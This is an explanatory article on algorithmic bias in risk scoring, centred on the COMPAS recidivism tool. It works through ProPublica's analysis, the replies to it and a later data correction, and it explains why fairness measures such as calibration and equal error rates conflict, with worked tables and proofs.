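# Algorithmic bias in criminal risk scores, school grading and medical diagnosis: the main cases compared

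## Scores, errors and what counts as discrimination

Algorithmic bias means unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal results that a formula or computer system produces for people of different races, sexes or other groups. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the term to problems at every stage of a system's life, from framing the task to deployment. The best-documented examples come from courts, schools and hospitals, which use such systems to estimate who will be arrested again, what grade a pupil deserves or which patient needs extra care. Most of these systems produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a particular outcome.

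### How a scoring system is made

Suppose a letting agency wants to know which applicants will fall behind with the rent. Its analysts begin by choosing a label, the recorded outcome that the system will predict; say, "paid late at least once in the first year". They then collect the records of former tenants, with facts that the agency knew when those tenants applied, such as income, years in the current job and earlier arrears. These facts are the variables. A fitting procedure searches for the weight on each variable that brings the scores closest to what actually happened. In the simplest case the result is a weighted sum,

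$$s = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3,$$

where the $x$'s are an applicant's income, years in the job and earlier arrears, and the $w$'s are the weights. Machine learning often replaces the sum with a more flexible function that may have millions of weights, but the principle is the same: adjust the weights until the output matches the past labels.

Before a score affects an applicant, the agency has to set a threshold score above which it treats people differently, for example by asking for a double deposit. In many settings, the score then goes to a person who makes the decision, such as a letting agent, a judge or a doctor.

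Much of the data used in such a system consists of proxies, which are recorded quantities that stand in for something unmeasured. The agency predicts late payment, for example, because reliability is hard to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a law-school admission test used as a proxy for legal ability. The word "proxy" also covers a variable that carries information about a protected trait. Where housing is segregated, a postcode carries a good deal of information about ethnicity, so deleting ethnicity from the data may change the scores very little.

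Before anyone relies on the scores, the system needs validation, which means testing it on people whose data were not used to build it, ideally those the agency will score. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the usual practice, in which analysts hold back part of their data, fit the model on the rest, and use the held-back part only when the model is final. This protects against a model that merely memorises its own records, but not against a change of population. Suresh and Guttag point out that data from Boston may not suit Indianapolis. Even careful testing on old records cannot show whether rejected applicants would have paid, because the agency has payment histories only for applicants it accepted. Courts, similarly, can observe new arrests only among defendants they released. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues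 (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, discuss this as the problem of selective labels.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the agency scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The score is either high or low, and the tool flags everyone with a high score. As an experiment, the agency accepts all 200 applicants and waits a year.

| | A: paid late | A: paid on time | B: paid late | B: paid on time |
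|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (high score) | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 |
| Not flagged (low score) | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

These invented counts yield all the standard measures.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the outcome | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share whom the system flags | 18/50 = 36% | 12/60 = 20% |
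| False negative rate | Among people with the outcome, the share whom the system fails to flag | 8/50 = 16% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people whom the system flags, the share with the outcome | 42/60 = 70% | 28/40 = 70% |

Among applicants who pay on time, those in group A are almost twice as likely as those in group B to be charged a double deposit. The tool's misses also favor group B, since 30% of its late payers avoid the double deposit, compared with 16% of group A's. A critic who wants error-rate balance, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, will call the tool biased against group A.

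The agency can reply that its tool satisfies predictive parity, which requires positive predictive value to be equal across groups. The tool is also calibrated, meaning that people given the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. In both groups, 70% of people with a high score pay late, as do 20% of people with a low score (8 of 40 in A, 12 of 60 in B). Many researchers define calibration more strictly and also require the score to equal the observed frequency, so that 70 of every 100 people who score 0.7 pay late.

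Mitchell and colleagues trace the disagreement over fairness measures to differing standpoints. Applicants are likely to judge a tool by its error rates, which compare people who had the same outcome. The letting agent has only the score when deciding, so predictive values, which compare people with the same score, fit the agent's position better. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no tool can equalise both measures across groups. This result became famous through the dispute over COMPAS, an American risk tool.

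The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry at one point defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, rather than of the actual negatives. Under that definition, the rate in the invented table is 30% for both groups (18/60 for A and 12/40 for B), so the disparity disappears.

Another common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a system ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If ties count as half, the letting tool has an AUC of 0.74 in group A and 0.75 in group B. If a vendor published only those two numbers, readers could not tell that the false positive rates are 16 percentage points apart.

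Whether false positives or false negatives are more harmful depends on what happens to the people flagged. False positives are the main harm when people can lose money or liberty because of a flag. In a hospital programme that offers extra care to high scorers, the false negative rate matters most, because patients whose needs the system misses don't get that care. Raising the threshold means fewer people are wrongly flagged, but more people who will have the outcome are missed.

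### Where bias can enter

Suresh and Guttag object to the habit of blaming all harm on "biased data" and distinguish six sources of it. Going through the steps of building a system gives a slightly different list of seven.

- The label. A company trains a hiring tool on human ratings of past candidates. If the raters marked women down, accurate predictions of the ratings will mark women down too.
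- The data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image-recognition systems, came from the United States and about 2% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a system trained on it recognised categories such as "bridegroom" less well in pictures from India and Pakistan.
- The variables. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency DUO chose students for fraud checks by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Ethnicity was not on the list. The rule was still twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background high risk, because they tend to live closer to their parents, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).
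- Measurement. Skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters, the devices that estimate oxygen in the blood, as draft guidance from the American medical regulator warns in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Any score that takes the reading as an input inherits the error.
- The threshold. In 2024 British police chiefs raised the match threshold of a face-search system after tests showed more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The change cut the bias. It also cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, and after complaints from police forces it lasted only until the following month, as Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report.
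- Software. QRISK2 is a formula for a patient's ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease. In 2016 a British supplier found that its program had been translating codes from medical records wrongly, so that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate, while the online version of the same formula worked properly. Geddes, in *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, puts the main danger at the threshold, where a small error could move a patient across the line for treatment.
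- Use. Police who patrol wherever past records point will mainly detect crime there, and the new records then seem to confirm the forecast. The International Ombudsman Institute's *FRA Report on artificial intelligence and discrimination* describes this feedback loop from a case study by the EU's rights agency.

Unlike the other cases, the QRISK2 fault is not linked to a particular group in the published accounts. It belongs in this comparison because a sound formula can still give wrong scores, and checking only the formula would not reveal why.

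The remedy for bias depends on where it enters. Suresh and Guttag compare the hiring tool with a smile detector that works badly for women. Adding photographs of women fixes the smile detector, but adding ratings of women does not help the hiring tool, because the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones. A human check at the end does not fully solve the problem either. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) stresses that trained staff review every possible match before police act on it. This should stop some mistakes, but the people wrongly flagged for review still come disproportionately from some groups. In the Dutch case, the later human stages made things worse. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* describes home visits and fines on sometimes very weak evidence, and reports that 97% of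 the students in the resulting court cases had a migration background.

### From a difference to discrimination

A difference in scores between groups is often not discriminatory. Seventy-year-olds get higher heart-risk scores than forty-year-olds because they have more heart disease, and a formula that did not reflect this would be less accurate.

Whether a difference is unfair is a moral question, and people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about it. The easier cases involve what Mitchell and colleagues call statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world, as when police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. Societal bias, where the data accurately describe an unjust world, is harder to judge. If past discrimination left one group poorer, a lender who correctly predicts more defaults in that group will pass the old injustice on. The philosopher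 Deborah Hellman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, holds that this gives the lender a moral reason not to act on the prediction, though other reasons can outweigh it. Some complaints involve no comparison between groups. A person can be wronged by an inaccurate score, or by one that nobody will explain, even if everyone else gets the same treatment.

Unlawful discrimination is narrower and concerns protected traits, which under Britain's Equality Act 2010 include age, disability, race, religion or belief, and sex. Direct discrimination (in US law, disparate treatment) means treating a person worse because of such a trait. Indirect discrimination (in US law, roughly, disparate impact) means applying a neutral-looking rule that burdens a protected group more, without sufficient justification. To justify a rule under the British Act, the organisation must show that it is "a proportionate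 means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Act makes an exception for age by allowing the same defence for direct discrimination, which is important for risk scores because they often use age. In *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024) stress that indirect discrimination in EU law does not require intent, so an organisation is responsible even if it did not know that its AI system put a group at a disadvantage.

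None of these legal definitions includes a false positive rate or a numerical cut-off. An applicant from group A might start with the simplest figures in the invented table, which show 60 people flagged in group A and 40 in group B. The argument would then be about justification.

A Dutch insurance case from 2014 shows how much that step matters. The insurer Dazure set life-insurance premiums partly by postcode, because postcode indicates income and people with lower incomes die earlier on average. The Dutch equality authority found that this put people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage, but judged it lawful because the aim was legitimate, outside experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy, and no equally practical alternative avoided the effect. The higher prices for poorer customers raised no separate legal issue, since income is not a protected trait in Dutch equality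 law, although some scholars think the law should protect people against that too. DUO also used a variable about where people live, and the government later apologised for discrimination in that case.

The US federal government has been moving away from disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI, the civil-rights provision that covers recipients of federal money (Federal Register, 2025), and the Department of Education has since done the same (US Department of Education, 2026). Former federal officials told HR Dive that private plaintiffs and states can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers.

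### Simple formulas and the main cases

Many of the systems in these debates do not use machine learning. DUO's rule had three variables. The kidney-function formula is arithmetic on a blood test, age and sex, and for years it included a term for race. England's 2020 exam grades came from a statistical procedure that relied heavily on each school's past results.

They became standard examples in AI ethics anyway, partly because of timing, as the COMPAS controversy set off much of the academic work on algorithmic fairness. A better reason is that machine learning involves the same choices of label, data, variables and threshold as a points table, and a short formula makes it easier to see which choice caused the harm. The cause is harder to trace in machine learning because a model with many variables can pick up proxies for a protected trait that nobody chose. But a simple formula offers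 little protection on its own. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the effect of DUO's three variables went unnoticed for over ten years and reached more than 350,000 students.

The main cases, by date:

- May 2016: the news organisation ProPublica publishes its analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida.
- July 2016: the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decides *State v. Loomis*, on the use of COMPAS in sentencing.
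- 2016: researchers publish OxRec, a reoffending score that the Dutch probation service later adopts.
- October 2019: researchers report in *Science* that an American care-management score understates the needs of Black patients.
- August 2020: England issues exam grades from a statistical model and withdraws them within days.
- September 2021: American kidney specialists recommend a kidney-function formula without a race term.
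- December 2021: researchers report that AI for reading chest X-rays misses disease more often in under-served groups.
- 2023: researchers report that detectors of AI-written text wrongly flag essays by non-native writers of English.

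## COMPAS in Broward County: the ProPublica analysis and the replies

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk-scoring system for people who pass through American courts, jails and probation offices. It dates from the 1990s and grew out of an older checklist, the LSI-R, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Its owner, called Northpointe at the time of the dispute, now trades as equivant.

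### From questionnaire to score

Soon after an arrest, staff complete a questionnaire, partly by interviewing the defendant and partly from official records. Its 137 questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none is about race. Most of the answers do not affect the recidivism score, which estimates the risk of a new offence within two years. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, that score has six inputs, and most of the other questions assess a person's needs. Northpointe told ProPublica's reporters that education and employment count towards the score, but it keeps the calculation secret.

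COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each score shows where a person ranks against a reference group, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of a new arrest.

Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial and what bond to set. Each defendant received at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court.

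*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) made these scores famous with the story of two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for stealing from a warehouse. Two examples picked with hindsight cannot establish racial bias, so the case against COMPAS has to rest on the statistics. Borden and Prater also differed in age by 23 years, and age was the strongest predictor of a high score in ProPublica's own analysis.

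### What ProPublica measured

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to about 80,000 county court records. In a random sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong.

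ProPublica counted people as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets, arrests for missing a hearing and charges for older offences. Its error tables cover the 7,214 people it judged to have enough follow-up, and it counted those with a medium or high score as flagged. ProPublica took that threshold from Northpointe's guide, in which the company tells agencies that medium and high scores deserve more interest than low ones.

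| | Black: new arrest | Black: no new arrest | White: new arrest | White: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (medium or high) | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Not flagged (low) | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
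| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white defendants with no new arrest to have a medium or high score, while white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between them grew. The violence score showed a similar gap in false positive rates (38% against 18%) and was much less reliable, as only 20% of the people it flagged had a new arrest for violence.

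### The "45 percent" claim

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after adjusting for prior crimes, later re-arrest, age and sex. The number comes from a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, which estimates the probability $p$ of a medium or high score:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,(\text{Black}) + 1.308\,(\text{under 25}) + 0.269\,(\text{number of priors}) + \dots$$

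The remaining terms cover sex, other ages and races, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person had a new arrest. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, with no priors and no later arrest, every term except the first is zero, and $p$ is 17.9%. For a Black man with the same record, $p$ is 25.9%, or 1.45 times as high. The 45% figure comes from this comparison and applies only to this baseline defendant. If both men are under 25 and have two priors, the probabilities are 58% and 69%, and the relative gap shrinks to 19%.

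Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret. The regression sorts age into three bands, so it treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old the same, although COMPAS may score them differently. If Black defendants tend to be younger within a band, some of the effect of age will appear as an effect of race. The regression also leaves out education and employment. It shows that race is associated with higher scores after adjusting for a few court facts, but not whether the remaining gap comes from the formula, from facts ProPublica did not have, or from inequality reflected in those facts.

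### Northpointe's defence

Northpointe replied in 2016 with a technical paper arguing that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, since flagged defendants of both races were later arrested again at about the same rate. The paper also claimed "accuracy equity", meaning that the scores rank people equally well within each race. ProPublica quotes the company as saying that false positive figures are of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

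ProPublica's data support both claims fairly well. The positive predictive values are four points apart, and on a ranking measure close to the AUC the reporters got 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Equal ranking accuracy is weak evidence of fairness, as the letting example showed. Predictive parity matters more, because it means a judge can read a flag in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. Together with the higher base rate among Black defendants, it also helps to explain the unequal error rates.

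COMPAS did less well by Northpointe's standard when ProPublica compared the sexes. Of the women with a high score, 47.5% reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of the men, so a high score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

In its reply to the company, ProPublica argued that COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants although only 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants although 39% did. This comparison depends on the threshold. If only high scores count, the tool flags about 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants, far fewer than had new arrests in either group. ProPublica also used the wrong denominator when it said that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants. That figure is the share of Black defendants *without a new arrest* whom COMPAS had flagged. Among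 flagged defendants, 37% of Black people and 41% of white people had no new arrest.

The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, thought a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's. His view describes the Broward numbers better than either side's headline does.

### Flores and colleagues on calibration

A more detailed defence came from outside the company in September 2016. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, were two criminal-justice researchers and an official of the federal courts' administrative office, and they said that they were not endorsing COMPAS. They argued that ProPublica had ignored the established way to test for bias, which psychologists developed for educational tests. It asks whether a given score goes with the same outcome rate in each group. Using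 ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, and a smaller file for violence, they found these re-arrest rates:

| Score band | Any arrest, white | Any arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

The scores look close to calibrated for arrests of any kind, which Flores and colleagues confirmed with a regression. Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times white defendants' before controlling for the score and 1.09 times after, which is not statistically distinguishable from equal odds. The scores look less well calibrated for violent arrests. The odds ratio after controlling for the score was 1.24, also not significant, but among defendants with high scores, 38% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants were re-arrested for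 violence. The same label therefore overstated white defendants' risk relative to Black defendants', the opposite of ProPublica's complaint.

They were right that ProPublica made too much of a racial difference in how well the score separated high from low risk, since that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their objection that ProPublica grouped medium scores with high ones is weaker. Their own table using only high scores has false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the disparity does not depend on that grouping.

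Flores and colleagues' main objection was that Northpointe had built the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, and that testing it on defendants awaiting trial was enough to discredit ProPublica's study. But Broward County was using the scale on defendants awaiting trial. If the scale was unsuitable for them, that is a reason to criticise the county, but the results were still worth examining.

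### An error in the shared data

All these parties worked from files ProPublica had assembled, and for three years nobody publicly pointed out a mistake in them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found one by plotting the dates on which people received their scores. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could be followed for two years. The reporters applied that cut-off to people without a new arrest but kept everyone with one, including 998 people scored after that date.

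The extra cases raised the base rate of new arrests within two years from 36.2% to the published 45.1%. Correcting the error did not change the false positive rates, since they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected correctly. The false negative rates barely changed (to 27.9% for Black defendants and 48.8% for white defendants), because the 998 extra cases had much the same mix of low and higher scores as the other people with new arrests.

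So the finding that made ProPublica's article famous still holds. But the predictive values fall from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The gap between the groups widens from four points to six, which slightly weakens Northpointe's claim of parity. More important for anyone who relies on the tool, only about half of the defendants with a medium or high score were re-arrested. The outcome rates that Flores and colleagues published are too high for the same reason.

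The correction also removes half of ProPublica's argument about the shares flagged. Barenstein's figures imply that COMPAS flagged about 32% of white defendants and that 30% of all white defendants had a new arrest, so the tool no longer appears to have underestimated their risk. For Black defendants the gap grows, with about 57% flagged and 43% having a new arrest.

### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

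In January 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicts any better than people with no training. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven facts supplied: sex, age, the charge, its degree, and the numbers of adult priors, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. The participants averaged 62% correct and COMPAS 65%. The participants' error rates also differed by the defendants' race. Dressel and Farid then fitted a formula using only age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

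Equivant replied that the study was wrong that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, that nobody had validated the two-variable formula on an independent sample, and that the results confirmed that COMPAS predicts well. The first two points are fair, though the first makes the success of a very short formula less surprising. But a tool can predict reasonably well and still add little to what anyone could work out from age and criminal record, and the company did not answer that criticism.

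Criticism of the human half of the experiment was more damaging. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, pointed out that the participants saw only relevant facts, learned after every answer whether they had been right, and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. Judges, by contrast, read long files with a lot of irrelevant detail and rarely learn what happened to the defendant afterwards.

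*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested how much those conditions mattered, with 645 participants and 32,250 predictions. Under conditions like the original ones, accuracy was nearly the same, at 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. The researchers then tested predictions of violent re-arrest, which was recorded for only 11% of the defendants in the sample. COMPAS was 89% accurate, but so is a rule that predicts no violence from anyone. People who received feedback were 83% accurate, and people without feedback only 60%, because they greatly overestimated the risk. People without feedback also did worse at ranking defendants by risk, a measure on which making the same prediction for everyone does no better than chance.

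Dressel and Farid's doubts about unaided formulas are therefore separate from their doubts about COMPAS. Statistical tools often beat unaided people in realistic conditions, although Scientific American reports that researchers on Dressel and Farid's study contested the new results. It is much less clear whether a court needs a secret commercial product to get that benefit, since a simple regression by Lin and colleagues reached 68% accuracy on the same Broward cases, three percentage points more than COMPAS.

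### Arrest as a label

All of these results are based on arrests, because no record exists of who commits crimes. The definition of recidivism is also broad, so a new arrest for driving with an expired licence counts, just as one for robbery does.

Unequal policing makes arrest a distorted proxy for crime. Dressel and Farid warned, in a passage that Holsinger and colleagues quote, that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. This could change the argument about fairness. If police caught 90% of Black reoffenders but only 75% of white ones, the published predictive values of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants would mean that 70% and 79% of those flagged really reoffended. A score that looks equally predictive for both races would then understate the risk of white defendants. These catch rates are invented, and nobody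 knows the true ones, so checking calibration against arrests cannot settle whether the score is fair. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, because some of its "false positives" may have committed crimes that the police never discovered.

Policing can also distort the inputs. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works through a hypothetical tool with ten yes-or-no risk factors and two groups, in each of which 3% of people will commit violence. Those who will do so have similar risk factors in both groups, but everyone else picks up more risk factors where policing is heavier. As a result, more than half of the people flagged in the less-policed group commit violence, compared with 11% in the more-policed group.

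Flores and colleagues held that racial differences in re-arrest reflect the behaviour of defendants and of the justice system, not bias in the test. This is reasonable as a statement about the formula, but a judge who detains someone wants to prevent crime, and a formula can predict arrests perfectly while being wrong about who is dangerous. Counting only violent crimes should reduce this problem, since victims report many of them and the count depends less on where police patrol. But some of the problem remains, and far fewer cases are left to test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) still describes valid proxies for offending as notoriously difficult to obtain.

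### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

The United States has no official register of the risk tools its courts use, so it is hard to establish how widely COMPAS is used now. equivant's *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) covers one part of a software suite with modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. The range of modules shows where the company hopes to sell its products, but not how many agencies now rely on the recidivism score.

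Recent audits have mostly reused data on the people whom Broward scored in 2013 and 2014. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, this is because many newer tools are proprietary, and data that link their scores to outcomes across several jurisdictions are often unavailable. ProPublica's file is public, so it has become a standard test set for fairness research. But *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a study of how soon defendants are re-arrested, cautions that one county may not represent places with different criminal-justice practices.

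*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the most direct new claim of bias. It estimates that Black people in the file received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than other people with similar criminal histories, socioeconomic status and location. Three methods of causal estimation gave this same range, but they all use the same records and have the same problem as ProPublica's 45% figure, because any relevant difference missing from the file can look like an effect of race. The file contains scores that the finished product gave to defendants, although the study describes it as COMPAS's training data. The data Northpointe used to build the formula have never been public.

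To measure how COMPAS scores affected judges' decisions to impose confinement, the study *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* compiles more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted the tool. ProPublica's data could not reveal this effect because they show how well the scores predicted arrests, not what judges would have decided without them.

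## Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides: the conflict between fairness measures

ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values are calculated from the same table of defendants and are arithmetically linked. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the link in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Because of this link, an imperfect tool used on two groups with different re-arrest rates could not have had both equal error rates and equal predictive values across the groups.

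### Chouldechova's identity

If a group of $N$ people has base rate $p$, then $pN$ of them have the outcome. The tool misses a share of these, the false negative rate (FNR), and flags the rest, so the number of correct flags is $pN(1-FNR)$.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

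$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

This equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any tool at any threshold. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, and the false positive rates must differ in proportion to $p/(1-p)$, the odds of the outcome, unless the PPV is 100%, meaning the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

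The counts that ProPublica published for Broward County fit the formula exactly, as they must:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, $p$ | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| $p/(1-p)$ | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| $(1-PPV)/PPV$ | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| $1-FNR$ | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |

The difference in base rates alone could produce a gap of 16 percentage points in false positive rates, compared with the actual gap of 21. This calculation gives both groups the PPV and FNR of all 7,214 defendants combined, about 61% and 37%, which results in false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap is wider mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest but only 52% of the white ones. The base rates used here are too high because of a data error that Barenstein found, but his corrected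 figures give almost the same false positive rates (43% and 25%).

Equal error rates would make flags more reliable for one group than the other. If both groups had the overall error rates (32% false positives and 37% false negatives), 67% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 56% of flagged white defendants. Judges would then have a reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant was Black.

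### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They asked when a score can meet three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction $v$ of the people who score $v$ have the outcome.
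- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are threshold-free versions of equal false positive and false negative rates. The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

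The proof is short. If ten people score 0.7 and the score is calibrated, seven of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to seven. The same is true at every score, so the average score in a group equals its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Then

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

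Balance requires both groups to have the same $x$ and the same $y$. If their base rates differ, the only solution is $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction. The invented letting tool, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2, shows what happens when prediction is imperfect. Late payers average 0.62 in group A and 0.55 in group B, while punctual payers average 0.38 and 0.30. Both of group A's averages are higher, although the tool is perfectly calibrated.

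When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them, but such a score is useless because it doesn't separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

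The proof holds however the scores are produced. A judge who sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk by experience produces the same kind of table as COMPAS, with the same conflict between fairness measures. Broward County would therefore have faced this conflict even if it had stopped using the software.

Another fairness measure requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, and it conflicts with both sides' measures. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates differ, it is incompatible with calibration and also with the two balance conditions together. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same result for flags, showing that a tool can have both equal flagging rates and equal error rates only if base rates are equal or it flags people at random. Chouldechova sets this measure aside for recidivism because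 she finds it hard to justify there, though it may suit hiring or admissions.

### Errors that fall on people with no new arrest

The case for putting error rates first begins with people who will not reoffend, who, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, have done nothing to warrant a higher score. Chouldechova shows how the scores can lead to unequal penalties. If a court gives every flagged defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average penalties for people who do not reoffend will differ between the groups. The gap equals the range of penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the range were 100 days, the Broward figures imply that Black defendants with no new arrest would serve an average of 21 days more than white defendants with no new arrest.

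The philosophers Babic and Johnson King, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argue that fairness requires equal care for each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unequal care. In Broward, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. Hellman considers such a difference only suggestive, because the ratio also depends on the base rates.

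These arguments apply in Broward because a flag there could count against a defendant's release. They would be weaker if a high score brought drug treatment or help with housing. The difficulty is that a judge doesn't know which defendants will reoffend, and so can promise equal treatment only to those with equal scores.

### The case for calibration

The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical measures that fairness requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his reason is that a score should mean the same thing as evidence, whatever a person's group. In his main example, people in two rooms each flip a coin with a known bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the coins in room A have a 90% chance of heads and half have 10%, while in room B half have 60% and half have 40%. A predictor uses each coin's true chance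 and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. No predictor could do better, and this one ignores which room a person is in. Yet among people who flip tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The base rate of heads is 50% in both rooms, so error rates can differ without unfairness even when base rates are equal.

The example shows that unequal error rates are not enough to prove unfairness. Its relevance to race is more doubtful, because the rooms have no history of injustice. Lazar and Stone argue that using a model as it stands is unfair if past injustice makes it less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it at reasonable cost.

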